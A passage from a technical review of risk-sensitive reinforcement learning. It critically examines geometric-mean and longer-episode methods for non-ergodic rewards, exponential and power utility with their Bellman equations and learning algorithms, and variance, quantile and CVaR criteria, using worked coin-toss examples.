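Sheng and Baumann tested the method on two standard control tasks. The baseline was multi-step Q-learning with λ = 0 and all other settings, including N, the same.

| | Lunar Lander | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Values stored in | A neural network | A table of discretised states |
| Window length N | 2 | 5 |
| Windows in the new method | Not overlapping | Overlapping |
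| Windows in the baseline | Overlapping | Overlapping |

With overlapping windows, the algorithm drops the oldest step and adds a new one, so a window can contain actions from several versions of the policy, whereas without overlap one policy produces the whole window. As the paper describes it, the Lunar Lander baseline differs from the new method in its windows as well as in λ, so the change in windows could account for some of the improvement.

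Sheng and Baumann measured returns over 100 test episodes for a range of λ values. They report in the text that every nonzero λ beat the baseline in Lunar Lander and that most did in cart-pole, but in the results caption they claim an improvement only for most values in both tasks. Both the median and mean return rose. Sheng and Baumann plot the results but do not report how much they vary between training runs.

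The higher mean makes it harder to credit the growth objective with the improvement. An agent that gives up some expected return for better growth should have a lower mean than one that successfully maximises expected return. If the mean rises too, the baseline had not found the policy with the highest expected return, and the extra term may simply have made learning easier. Compressing large rewards could do this, as Pohlen and colleagues intended with their function.

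Neither task has the multiplicative rewards that motivate a geometric mean. In Lunar Lander, an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to bring it down on a landing pad. According to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* documentation, the agent loses 0.3 points for each frame in which the main engine fires and 0.03 for each frame in which a side engine fires, and the episode ends with +100 for a safe landing or −100 for a crash. Other points depend on position, speed, tilt and contact with the ground, and none of these rewards scales with the points already earned.

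With N = 2, the signed root gives fuel use more weight relative to crashing. The penalty for a crash is about 167 times the penalty for firing the main engine for two frames in the raw rewards, but about 13 times after the root. The better results may therefore have come despite this change, or because the relatively heavier fuel penalty happened to help.

In cart-pole, the growth term can have hardly any influence at most values of λ. The agent receives +1 for each step in which the pole is balanced and −1 if it falls. With γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards for five balanced steps and for four balanced steps followed by a fall differ by 1.92, while the growth term, including its factor of 1 − γ^5, differs by only 0.0066. Growth therefore accounts for about 0.3% of the combined difference between these two windows at λ = 0.5, and about a quarter at λ = 0.99.

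Here λ mainly shrinks the rewards. At λ = 0.5, five balanced steps add about 2.5 to the target instead of 4.9. Shrinking all rewards equally leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can affect learning, for example by changing the size of the rewards relative to the initial table values. A baseline with rewards multiplied by 1 − λ and no growth term would show how much of the improvement comes from scaling.

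### Discrete actions and two settings to tune

The algorithm chooses the action with the highest value in its table or network, so it currently works only with a discrete set of actions. Lunar Lander has four actions, but the coin toss allows any stake between 0 and 1, so a user would have to give the agent a list of stakes to choose from. Sheng and Baumann plan to extend the method to continuous spaces.

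Baumann and colleagues also note that users have to tune both λ and N. The right λ depends on the scale of the rewards, so a value that works in one task may not work in another. Tuning N is harder because N sets both the number of rewards in each update and the root in the growth estimate. If a longer window improves performance, it may be because multi-step learning works better, as it did in mountain car, or because the agent's attitude to risk has changed.

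## Training on longer episodes without changing the reward

Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, lengthen the training episodes without changing the reward or the objective. Their agent faces the same compounding choice M times in each episode, so it experiences how gains and losses build on one another. By contrast, a logarithm, a learned transformation or a geometric-mean term changes what an agent maximises.

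They first proposed this method in *Reinforcement learning in path-dependent, non-ergodic contexts* (Proceedings of the Royal Society A, 2025), for agents that keep their values in tables. The 2026 paper extends it to neural networks and presents it as an alternative to earlier approaches, which it describes as all needing advance knowledge of the dynamics. The logarithm does require this knowledge, but Baumann and colleagues learned their transformation from recorded rewards.

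### When to take the safe option

In the first test, an agent starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option multiplies wealth by 1.2. The risky one halves wealth with probability p and doubles it otherwise. An agent that maximises expected wealth switches to the safe option when the average multipliers are equal:

0.5p + 2(1 − p) = 1.2, so p = 0.8/1.5 ≈ 0.533.

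An agent that maximises growth compares average logarithms:

p log 0.5 + (1 − p) log 2 = log 1.2, so p = log(2/1.2)/log 4 ≈ 0.368.

The two agents disagree whenever p lies between these values. At p = 0.45, for example, the risky option raises expected wealth by 32.5% a round, but typical wealth by only about 7%. After 20 rounds, the safe option multiplies wealth by 38, and an agent that always takes the risky option has only a 25% chance of ending with more.

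Verbruggen and colleagues trained 40 agents for each setting, with 10,000 episodes per agent. The agents used a deep Q-network, which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. The network was small, with a single hidden layer of 16 units and current wealth as its only input. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of safe choices at each p, and defined the switching point as the value of p where the curve crosses one half.

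With one decision per episode, the switching point was close to 0.533. It moved towards 0.368 as M increased, and most of the change required only a few repetitions. A lower switching point shows that the agents became more cautious, but only a value close to 0.368 suggests that they were maximising growth. Samuelson's square-root bettor, for instance, would switch at 0.451.

### How much to stake

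In the second test, the agent chooses the fraction F of its wealth to stake on a bet that multiplies the stake by either 3 or 0.2. If q is the chance of winning, the Kelly fraction is 1.75q − 0.5, limited to values between 0 and 1. When q is 0.5, the Kelly fraction is 0.375, and typical wealth then grows by about 10.7% a round.

An agent that maximises expected wealth stakes everything whenever q exceeds 2/7, or about 28.6%. When q is 50%, staking everything raises expected wealth by 60% a round but shrinks typical wealth by about 22.5% a round.

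Q-learning chooses from a list of actions, so Verbruggen and colleagues used an actor-critic algorithm, which can choose any fraction F. The actor network outputs F, and the critic network estimates the return. The agent starts each episode with a wealth of 10 and chooses F once. The environment applies that fraction in each of M rounds, and the reward is the total change in wealth, W_M − W_0.

Verbruggen and colleagues trained 20 agents per setting for 100,000 episodes each, with M, the number of rounds per episode, set to 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. With one round per episode, the agents came close to the all-or-nothing policy. The average squared distance between their stakes and the Kelly fraction fell as M increased. The researchers describe the best results as near-perfect alignment with Kelly, and report that alignment was already strong with relatively few rounds.

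In a harder version, q changed at random between episodes, and one agent had to learn the right stake for every q. Training took more episodes and longer games, and was less stable. Verbruggen and colleagues say that agents trained on few rounds followed an expected-value strategy and "underestimat[ed]" the best stake. These descriptions conflict. An expected-value maximiser never stakes less than the Kelly fraction in this game, so agents that staked too little must have learned a different strategy.

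In their 2026 tutorial, Baumann and colleagues applied the same kind of training to the coin toss. They tested the learned policy first by repeating its chosen stake, then by feeding the agent's rescaled current wealth back into the network each round. The policy did better than an agent trained on single steps in both tests, but the tutorial shows only plots of individual runs.

### Expected wealth still favours the full stake

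As in the coin toss, longer episodes do not change which stake has the highest expected return. At even odds in the second test, expected wealth is multiplied by 1 + 0.6F each round, so an agent that maximised its expected return would stake everything in 20-round episodes too.

The tutorial, which Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis co-wrote, attributes the cautious policies to sampling. As episodes get longer, very large outcomes become exceptionally rare, so the agent learns mostly from typical runs. With M = 20, about 64% of the expected wealth under a full stake comes from runs with at least 19 wins. The chance of such a run is 21/2^20, so even an agent that staked everything in all 100,000 training episodes would see only about two such runs.

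Physicists have described the same effect in other systems. *Phase transitions in two-dimensional random Potts models* compares sums and products of random numbers. The average of the sums settles quickly as the sample grows. But the average of the products depends mostly on events so rare that a small sample contains only typical values. *Fat Tails and Black Swans* (2021) studies a quantity that compounds until it resets at random, and finds that its average can remain erratic even over a million simulated runs.

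The table applies the sampling argument to each value of M in the second test, at even odds, and shows wealth as a multiple of the starting sum.

| Rounds M | Expected wealth, full stake | Expected wealth, Kelly fraction | Runs that supply over half of the full-stake expectation | Number of such runs in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1 win | 50,000 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2 wins | 25,000 |
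| 5 | 10.5 | 2.8 | 5 wins | 3,125 |
| 10 | 110 | 7.6 | 10 wins | 98 |
| 20 | 12,089 | 58 | 19 or 20 wins | 2 |

### Rare runs can still dominate a sample

Two runs are enough to affect an average, so the last row supports the sampling explanation less than it seems to. A run with 19 wins and one loss multiplies wealth by 232 million, and two such runs bring the average over 100,000 full-stake runs to about 9,000 times the starting wealth. Without them, the average would still be about 4,300, because runs with 16 to 18 wins also end with enormous wealth. The average at the Kelly fraction is only about 58, so an agent that compared these averages would stake everything.

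1,000 runs at each stake would almost always be enough to give the full stake the higher average. At M = 5, an agent that staked everything would win five rounds in a row more than 3,000 times during training. If agents trained on five-round episodes moved well away from the full stake, as the reported results suggest, it cannot be because they never saw a winning run.

The sampling explanation works better for longer episodes. Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, proved that the average over any fixed number of runs eventually grows at the same rate as a single run. They cite an argument by Redner (1990) that the number of runs needed to see the expected value rises exponentially with run length.

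Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion*, estimate that the average of N runs follows the expected value for a time of about 2 log N/σ², where σ is the volatility, before the luckiest run begins to dominate. For 100,000 runs of this bet, their formula, which assumes normally distributed shocks, gives about 13 rounds. A direct calculation for the two-outcome bet gives about 25. The runs that contribute most to the full-stake expectation win about 94% of their rounds, and the chance of such a run falls by a factor of about 1.6 with each extra round, to roughly 1 in 100,000 after 25 rounds. The longest episodes in the test had 20 rounds, which is below the 25-round estimate.

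Even beyond 25 rounds, an agent that compared averages would not switch straight to the Kelly fraction. It would choose roughly the stake that suits the luckiest run:

| Rounds per episode | Wins in the luckiest of 100,000 runs | Best stake for that run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 19 | 100% |
| 100 | about 71 | 74% |
| 1,000 | about 567 | 49% |
| 10,000 | about 5,220 | 41% |

The same rough calculation fits the losing and winning policies that Baumann got from PPO with raw rewards on the coin toss. PPO learned the losing policy from 10,000 episodes of 100 tosses, where the luckiest run has about 69 heads and the best stake for that run is 100%. It learned the winning policy from 1,000 episodes of 10,000 tosses, where the luckiest run has about 5,160 heads and the best stake is 32%, which makes wealth grow in the long run. So sampling probably does matter when episodes are very long, but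 repeating a choice 100 times per episode was not enough for PPO to learn a winning policy.

### How much one lucky episode can change the policy

The actor-critic algorithm's policy updates might explain the cautious stakes at M = 20 if sampling doesn't. According to the pseudocode, the agent updates both networks after every episode using only that episode's return, rather than averaging its 100,000 returns. A rare return can therefore affect the policy only through the update it causes and the few that follow.

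The agents used Adam, a common optimiser that divides each update by a running measure of the size of recent gradients. With plain gradient steps, the update would be proportional to how far the return exceeded the critic's estimate, so a return of 2.3 billion (19 wins from a starting wealth of 10) would completely change the policy. With Adam's usual settings and the paper's learning rate of 0.001, a single extreme gradient moves each weight by only about 0.03 in total, whether it is a thousand or a billion times larger than the others. The extreme gradient also inflates the running measure, which shrinks the updates from ordinary episodes for thousands of episodes.

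The agent's policy then depends more on how often a stake gives a good return than on how large the best returns are. In 20 rounds at even odds, the median run has 10 wins, and a stake of exactly 37.5% maximises its final wealth. With one round per episode, gains and losses are similar in size and equally common, so Adam's limit hardly matters and the larger gains still favour the full stake. This would explain both ends of the reported results, but Verbruggen and colleagues do not discuss it, and a trained agent might behave differently.

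The move to lower stakes also reinforces itself, because the actor then rarely tries high stakes and so collects even fewer of the returns that might move it back. An agent that stakes everything in a tenth of its episodes has only about an 18% chance of ever seeing a full-stake run with 19 or more wins.

### The smooth L1 loss

Another possible cause is the loss function, which measures how far a network's estimates are from its targets. Verbruggen and colleagues list the smooth L1 loss in the settings for both tests. This loss is half the squared error for errors below 1 and increases linearly for larger errors. The mean minimises squared error and the median minimises absolute error, so when returns are widely spread, a network trained with this loss learns a value shifted from the mean towards the median.

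The expected return can be far higher than the median return. With a starting wealth of 10 and a full stake over 20 rounds at even odds, the expected return is about 121,000, but the median is −9.94.

In the staking test, however, the loss applies only to the critic, and the pseudocode shows an ordinary squared error there. The actor subtracts the critic's estimate from each return to reduce noise. This baseline leaves the average policy gradient unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on the stake the actor has just chosen, so replacing the mean with the median in the critic doesn't by itself make the objective more risk-averse. It could still affect the updates after Adam rescales the gradients.

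The loss matters more in the switching test, because the Q-network's estimates determine which option the agent takes. But the loss doesn't change the switching point when there is one decision and starting wealth is 1. If the network's estimate for the risky option is 1.2, the same as for the safe one, its errors are 0.7 when wealth halves and 0.8 when it doubles. The loss is quadratic for errors below 1, so the switching point stays at 0.533.

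At higher wealth, the errors exceed 1 and the estimate moves towards the median. For a single round, the median outcome of the risky option changes from doubling to halving at p = 0.5, so the switching point becomes 0.5. The loss can therefore explain part of the shift when the network learns one step at a time, but not a shift all the way to 0.368.

It could explain more if each target were the final wealth of a whole episode. For 20 rounds of the same choice, the risky option has the higher median final wealth when p is below about 0.377. This threshold is already close to the growth-rate value, and the gap closes as episodes get longer.

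### What the switching test rewards

The 2026 pseudocode uses the one-step targets of ordinary Q-learning, so each target contains the result of only one gamble. Near the switching point, both results are common. The agent can build up its estimate of the expected value one step at a time, without having to see 19 wins in a row. The sampling explanation therefore applies less well to this test than to the staking test.

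The tutorial describes a similar problem in the table-based version. When the agent had a separate state for each time step, it took longer to adopt the growth-rate policy, and the updates had to use the return of the whole episode. Verbruggen and colleagues do not explain why a deep Q-network with one-step targets would change its policy after only a few repetitions.

The pseudocode also doesn't define the reward. According to the text, the reward is the multiplier itself, so each round would give 0.5, 1.2 or 2 regardless of wealth, and nothing would compound. The expected total would then favour the risky option whenever p is below 0.533, however long the episode, and as M grows, the typical total would approach the same ranking. A move towards 0.368 would need a cause other than compounding or rare runs.

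If the reward is the change in wealth, as in the staking test, it does compound, but the pseudocode has another problem. It adds the estimated value of future rounds even after the last round of an episode, as though the game continued. The discount factor is 0.9, so the safe option alone multiplies discounted wealth by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 per round, and the values have no finite limit. The program itself may handle the last round correctly, but the pseudocode does not show this.

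The training settings make the result even harder to interpret. The network learned from batches of only two recent transitions, with a learning rate of 0.8, which is 800 times the rate in the staking test. With Adam, a single update can change each weight by roughly 0.8, so the network's estimates may depend heavily on the last few gambles.

### Changing the number of episodes and the batch size

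The sampling explanation could be tested without changing the game. If it is correct, training for more episodes with M fixed should produce more of the rare, very large returns and move the policy back towards maximising expected value. Larger batches should have the same effect, since each update would average over more runs. Verbruggen and colleagues did not test this in the 2026 paper. They varied M and the odds but kept the number of episodes and the batch size fixed within each test.

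More episodes and larger batches could also help to distinguish between the explanations. If Adam's limit on the size of each update causes the caution, more episodes with one update each should make little difference, because each lucky return would still have only a limited effect. Averaging thousands of episodes before each update should matter much more. With M = 5, about 300 of every 10,000 full-stake episodes have five straight wins, so the average over a batch of that size should clearly favour the full stake. Another check would be to repeat the staking test with plain gradient steps and suitably small learning rates.

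If the agent's caution depends on how few episodes it sees or how it processes large returns, more data, a larger batch or a different optimiser could make the same agent stake more, with no change to its reward. Longer episodes also require the agent to learn how states develop over time, which Baumann and colleagues expect to be difficult in complex environments.

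## Exponential and power utility in risk-sensitive control

Training on longer episodes can make an agent cautious, but the amount of caution depends on details such as the optimiser. In risk-sensitive control, the designer sets it directly through a parameter β in the objective. Howard and Matheson applied this idea to Markov decision processes in 1972. Their approach replaces the expected return E[R] with the entropic criterion

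(1/β) log E[exp(βR)].

A negative β makes the agent risk-averse and a positive β makes it risk-seeking. When β is close to zero,

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)] ≈ E[R] + (β/2) Var[R],

so a risk-averse agent gives up some average return to reduce the variance.

Suppose the return is 0 or 10 with equal probability. At β = −0.1 the criterion is 3.80, close to the approximation's 3.75. At β = −1 the criterion is 0.69, but the approximation gives −7.5, which is lower than either possible return. The mean-variance approximation is therefore accurate only when the product of |β| and the spread of returns is small.

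Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, use another form of the criterion to argue that it makes policies robust. If p is the true distribution of returns and β is negative, the criterion equals the minimum, over all other distributions q, of

E_q[R] + KL(q, p)/|β|.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much q differs from p. In the example with β = −0.1, the minimum occurs when q lowers the chance of getting 10 from 50% to 27%. The average return is then 2.69, and the KL term adds 1.11 to give 3.80. A risk-averse agent thus acts as if the odds were worse than they are, and a larger |β| makes it more pessimistic.

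### A Bellman equation that multiplies

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, which gives the criterion its own Bellman equation. For a negative β, a higher score means a lower E[exp(βR)]. Let Z_n(s) be the lowest value of E[exp(βR)] that the agent can achieve from state s with n steps left. Then Z_0 = 1 and

Z_n(s) = min over a of E[e^(βr) Z_(n−1)(s′)].

The ordinary Bellman equation adds the reward to the value of the next state, whereas the equation for exponential utility multiplies the two. Biswas and Borkar (2023), in their survey *Ergodic Risk-sensitive control*, say that this recursion made exponential utility attractive, because a weighted sum of mean and variance lacks one like it.

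With discounting, the recursion is no longer exact, because multiplying later rewards by γ changes the risk parameter for the return from the next state from β to βγ. With γ = 0.99, the agent's aversion to risk in later rewards halves every 69 steps, and an exact recursion has to account for this. Noorani and colleagues use a simpler recursion that raises the next state's value to the power γ, which they acknowledge is exact only without discounting.

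### Long runs and the largest eigenvalue

Under a fixed policy, let M be the matrix with entries P(s, s′)e^(βr(s)), where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. Summing row s of the T-th power of M gives E[exp(βR)] for T steps from s. If every state can reach every other, this sum grows or shrinks like λ^T, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of M. The criterion per step therefore converges to

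(1/β) log λ.

The machine from the start of the report earns 6 per step when working, breaks with probability 0.1 and recovers with probability 0.5, so its time average is 5. At β = −0.1, λ is 0.663 and the criterion is 4.12 per step. An agent with this β would prefer a sure 4.2 per step to the machine, even though the machine earns more in almost every long run.

At β = −1 the criterion falls to 0.69, because it depends almost entirely on runs in which the machine stays broken. The chance of such a run halves with every step, but e^(βR) is so much larger in these runs that they still dominate the expectation. The entropic criterion therefore does not measure what happens in a typical long run, even when the rewards are ergodic.

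These rare runs also make the criterion hard to estimate. Over 100 steps starting with a working machine, the exact score at β = −1 is 0.76 per step. The chance that a run averages less than 2 per step is below one in a billion, so an estimate from a million sampled runs would almost certainly be above 2.

### Convergence of the learning algorithms

When the agent can choose its actions, the long-run problem is to find a number λ and positive values v(s) such that

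λ v(s) = min over a of E[e^(βr) v(s′)].

Biswas and Borkar report that a solution exists for every nonzero β if there are finitely many states and every state can reach every other under every stationary policy. The best score is then the same from every starting state, and a policy that always picks a minimising action is optimal. They state these results for costs, so their signs are reversed.

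This condition is stricter than weak communication, which was enough for average-reward Q-learning, because states that the agent leaves for good can still affect the score. Suppose an agent starts in a state with no reward and has a 50% chance at each step of moving permanently to a state with a reward of 5 per step. Its time average is 5 in almost every run. But at β = −1, its score is 0.69 per step from the first state and 5 from the second, because the rare runs that never leave the first state dominate the expectation.

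With infinitely many states, the guarantees can be very narrow. One theorem in the survey assumes bounded costs and a state that the process reaches within K steps on average, from any start and under any stationary policy. If K = 10 and costs lie between −1 and 1, the theorem covers only risk parameters with absolute value up to about 0.004. It does not apply to the coin toss, because wealth has no such state and its changes are unbounded.

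Borkar's Q-learning algorithm solves the finite problem from experience. With reward r, next state s′ and learning rate α, the update is

q(s, a) ← (1 − α) q(s, a) + α e^(βr) min q(s′, a′) / q(s_0, a_0).

The denominator is the entry for one fixed state and action, and it converges to λ. Dividing by it keeps the entries from growing or shrinking forever. The survey's printed update omits the factor that contains the cost, although its equation for the Q-values includes it. Without that factor, the agent could not learn which actions have high costs.

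Borkar proved that the entries converge with probability one if the chain is irreducible and aperiodic under every stationary policy, the agent keeps trying every action in every state often enough, and the learning rates shrink suitably. Because the algorithm learns from single steps, it doesn't need data from a whole run in which the machine stays broken. But the theorem requires a table, and the survey gives no comparable guarantee for neural networks.

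Borkar also developed an actor-critic method in which the critic learns faster than the actor, so the policy is almost fixed while the critic learns. The proof covers policies that store action probabilities directly. According to Biswas and Borkar, the version for a policy with fewer parameters requires a model of the environment, though later researchers proposed a way to avoid this requirement. They also report that linear approximation works for evaluating a fixed policy, but its guarantees don't extend to Q-learning with the minimum.

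In 2023, they called learning for the long-run criterion "a wide open area". Later work on risk-sensitive methods includes *Ergodic Risk Sensitive Control of Diffusions under a General Structural Hypothesis* (2025), on continuous-time processes, and *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026), on learning.

### Raw wealth and a fixed stake

In the coin toss, the entropic criterion gives poor results if the return is raw wealth. Let a = −β be the degree of risk aversion and x = FW the sum the agent stakes. Heads adds 0.5x and tails takes 0.4x, so the agent minimises

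½ e^(−0.5ax) + ½ e^(0.4ax).

The minimum occurs where e^(0.9ax) = 1.25, which gives x ≈ 0.248/a. This formula does not include current wealth, so the best stake is the same in every round as long as the agent can afford it. With a wealth of 100 and a = 1, the agent stakes 0.248, so F is about 0.0025. After 1,000 rounds its wealth is typically about 112, compared with about 49,800 at the Kelly fraction.

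Changing a does not solve the problem. For any positive a, the agent stakes a fixed sum regardless of its wealth, so its wealth grows linearly and the growth rate tends to zero. With a = 0.01, for example, the agent stakes about a quarter of its wealth when it has 100, but only 0.25% when it has 10,000.

Baumann and colleagues trained PPO on the coin toss with an exponential transformation of wealth. Their risk-averse agents consistently learned F = 0, which is close to the calculated optimum if a was around 1, but Baumann and colleagues do not report the values of a they used. Vanishing rewards could also have contributed, because at a wealth of 100 and a = 1 the transformed wealth is about 10^(−44) in magnitude, which would give a network almost nothing to learn from.

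The risk-seeking agents had numerical problems instead. With β = 1, e^W already exceeds the largest single-precision number at a wealth of 100. A risk-seeking agent would stake everything, since the expected value of e^W increases with the stake. Five heads in a row would then take its wealth to 759, where e^W overflows double precision too.

Baumann and colleagues also used Itô's rule to find which dynamics make the exponential an ergodicity transformation. They found that the return must be logarithmic in time, whereas typical wealth in the coin toss grows or shrinks exponentially. Their example is a robot arm that approaches its target quickly at first and then more slowly.

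The result depends on the signs of β and the drift of the transformed return. If both are positive, the return can grow like log t, as in Peters and Adamou's e^W example. If β is negative and the drift is positive, the return becomes infinite in finite time, as with the utility −1/W. For example, with β = −1, a drift of 0.1 and no noise, the return is −log(1 − 0.1t), which becomes infinite at t = 10. If both are negative, the return falls like −log t. This resembles the robot arm's return, because the arm's rewards are negative distances to the target. But the result gives no reason to use risk-averse exponential utility when returns keep growing.

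### Log wealth gives power utility

Applying the criterion to log wealth avoids the fixed stake. Writing θ for the risk parameter and using exp(θ log W) = W^θ, the objective becomes

(1/θ) log E[W_T^θ].

The exponential criterion applied to log wealth, (1/θ) log E[W^θ], ranks policies the same way as expected power utility, E[W^θ/θ]. As θ approaches zero, it becomes expected log wealth, so maximising growth is the risk-neutral case with respect to log wealth. At θ = 1 it is the logarithm of expected wealth, so maximising expected wealth is a risk-seeking case.

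In the coin toss, each round multiplies wealth by an independent factor m under a fixed stake, so E[W_T^θ] = W_0^θ (E[m^θ])^T. The best stake is therefore the same at every horizon, and changing stakes during the game doesn't improve the objective. Setting the derivative to zero gives

[(1 + 0.5F)/(1 − 0.4F)]^(1−θ) = 1.25.

At θ = ½ this gives F = 0.5, the same stake as Samuelson's square-root bettor. Above θ ≈ 0.76 the solution exceeds 1, so the agent stakes everything. For the other values in the table, the best stake is close to 0.25/(1 − θ).

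| θ | Best stake | Growth rate per round | Sure growth rate with the same score | Heads probability at which Kelly gives the same stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | −5.3% | 4.9% | 66.7% or more |
| ½ | 50% | 0 | 1.24% | 55.6% |
| 0 | 25% | 0.62% | 0.62% | 50% |
| −1 | 12.5% | 0.47% | 0.31% | 47.2% |
| −3 | 6.2% | 0.27% | 0.15% | 45.8% |
| −9 | 2.5% | 0.12% | 0.06% | 45.0% |

Biswas and Borkar show that the same link holds in continuous time. For an investor who holds a share F in an asset with drift μ and volatility σ, and the rest in a safe asset with return r, maximising power utility is equivalent to maximising

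r + F(μ − r) − ½(1 − θ)σ²F².

The last term of the ordinary growth rate subtracts ½σ²F² for volatility. Power utility multiplies this deduction by 1 − θ, so the best share is the growth-optimal share divided by 1 − θ. This is the expected-utility rule that Toda compared with growth optimisation, with η = 1 − θ.

The multiplicative Bellman equation extends the family to MDPs in which actions affect future gambles. If a transition multiplies wealth by m(s, a, s′), m^θ replaces the factor e^(βr). When there are finitely many states and all the factors are positive, Borkar's Q-learning can find the best policy for a chosen negative θ under the same conditions as before.

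### Who chooses θ

In the coin toss, maximising long-run growth requires θ = 0. If the designer cares instead about wealth at a fixed date, as Samuelson did, the choice of θ is a matter of taste.

A designer who wants growth may still have reason to choose a negative θ if the odds are uncertain. The last column of the table follows from the KL form of the criterion. An agent with θ = −1 stakes the same as a Kelly bettor who thinks heads has a probability of 47.2%, so θ can be set according to how wrong the odds might be. After 100 tosses, the standard error of the estimated probability is five percentage points. If the estimate is 50%, allowing for one standard error means planning for 45%, or θ = −9. After 1,000 tosses, the standard error is 1.6 points, and θ ≈ −0.4 is enough. Set this way, θ approaches zero as the agent learns the odds.

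A designer can also set θ from a target growth rate. Noorani and colleagues cite a theorem by Noorani and Baras that relates the risk-averse criterion to how quickly the chance of a return below some level falls as the run gets longer. If the target in the coin toss is for wealth to grow by at least 0.3% a round, the chance of missing it in the long run falls fastest at a stake of about 17%, which corresponds to θ ≈ −0.44. If the target is only to avoid a loss, the best stake approaches zero.

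A negative θ is harder to justify over a long horizon when the odds are known and the agent has no target of this kind. At θ = −1, the score depends mainly on runs in which about 47.2% of tosses are heads. Fewer than one in ten million runs of 10,000 tosses have so few heads, yet the agent gives up a quarter of the maximum growth rate to protect itself against them. The best stake stays the same as the horizon grows, even though these runs become rarer.

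Any chance of losing everything makes the score minus infinity when θ is negative, as with the logarithm, but not when θ is positive. If each round carried an added 0.1% chance of ruin, an agent with θ above about 0.14 would still play, even though it would almost surely be ruined in a long run.

### Policy gradients with exponential criteria

Noorani and Baras introduced a risk-sensitive version of REINFORCE in 2021. Ordinary REINFORCE weights each action by the discounted return that follows it, R_t. The risk-sensitive version uses

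(1/β) e^(βR_t).

When β is negative, every weight is negative, but the weights are largest in magnitude for actions that led to low returns. The algorithm therefore makes those actions less likely.

Noorani and colleagues compared the two versions on cart-pole and on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a double pendulum by driving only one joint. They trained each agent for 2,000 episodes and tested it for 1,000, and repeated this with ten random seeds. In cart-pole they trained with a pole length of 0.5 and tested with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8, and in Acrobot they trained with a link length of 1 and tested with lengths from 0.7 to 1.3.

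On cart-pole with the pole at its training length, mean return and tail averages did not differ significantly between β = −0.1, β = 0.1 and plain REINFORCE. Both risk-sensitive versions learned faster and worked over a wider range of pole lengths, and the risk-averse version did best. On Acrobot, plain REINFORCE did not learn the task, while the risk-sensitive versions performed about as well as, or slightly better than, REINFORCE with a noise-reducing baseline.

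These results don't show that the attitude to risk caused the improvement. The exact gradient of E[exp(βR)] weights every action by the exponential of the whole episode's return, but the algorithm uses only the rewards after the action. Omitting the earlier rewards is harmless in ordinary REINFORCE, because they form a separate term that averages to zero. In the exponential version they are a factor, so omitting them changes how much each step counts. In a 200-step cart-pole episode with β = −0.1 and γ = 0.99, the last action has about 700 times the weight of the first. The extra weight on actions just before the pole falls might speed up learning whatever the attitude to risk.

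The algorithm's built-in baseline is also less clear than Noorani and colleagues suggest. They expand the weight as

1/β + R_t + βR_t²/2 + …

and treat everything except R_t as a baseline. Only the constant 1/β is one in the usual sense. The later terms depend on the return, so they change what the agent maximises.

They also developed an actor-critic version that updates after every step. On cart-pole, it performed about as well after 2,000 episodes as the ordinary version did after 5,000, and negative values of β made it considerably more robust to changes in pole length. The printed update divides by |β|, which would make actions with bad results more likely when β is negative. The agents learned the task, so the code presumably has the correct sign.

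The main risk-averse test on cart-pole used β = −0.001. The discounted return is at most 100, so the exponential is almost linear over this range, and a standard deviation of 20 points would lower the score by only about 0.2 points. Noorani and colleagues found that any small negative β was roughly adequate, which they present as an advantage because it needs little tuning. But the objective approaches the ordinary expected return as β approaches zero, so any benefit from risk aversion should shrink too. If it doesn't, other changes to the algorithm are a more likely cause of the benefit. Training the same algorithm with β = −0.000001 would help to separate the two explanations.

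The theoretical guarantee does not cover these tests either. It bounds the chance of a low return when the KL divergence between the training and test conditions is at most ε, with a term proportional to ε/|β|. In the standard versions of both tasks, the current state and action determine the next state. Changing the length of a pole or link produces transitions that were impossible in training, so the KL divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

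## Criteria based on variance, quantiles and the worst outcomes

Exponential utility expresses an attitude to risk through a parameter that is hard to interpret. Three other kinds of risk-sensitive criteria refer directly to the spread or the tails of the return:

- Mean-variance criteria subtract a multiple of the variance from the expected return, or maximise the expected return subject to a limit on the variance.
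- Quantile criteria maximise the return that a chosen share of runs fail to exceed. If the share is one half, this is the median.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it equals the expected return, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst possible return.

Suppose an agent with a wealth of 100 plays two rounds of the coin toss. If it stakes everything, it ends with 225, 90, 90 or 36, each with probability one quarter. The median is 90. The worst half of the outcomes is 36 and 90, so the CVaR at α = 0.5 is their mean, 63.

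| Fraction staked | Mean | Variance | Mean minus 0.005 × variance | Median | CVaR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 102.5 | 261 | 101.2 | 101.3 | 91.1 |
| 1 | 110.3 | 4,875 | 85.9 | 90 | 63 |

Of these three stakes, the mean favours 100%, the median and the mean-variance score favour 25%, and CVaR favours not playing.

The variance counts good surprises as well as bad ones, so penalising it can lead an agent to throw away reward. Suppose an agent's score is its mean return minus the variance, and its return so far is 0 or 10 with equal probability. Its score is 5 − 25 = −20. If it throws away 9 whenever it has 10, its return is 0 or 1 and its score rises to 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, warn that after unexpectedly large early rewards, a decision maker may seek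 losses to keep the variance small.

### Plans that stop being best

Most of these criteria have no Bellman equation on the original state, because the plan that is best at the start may no longer be best later.

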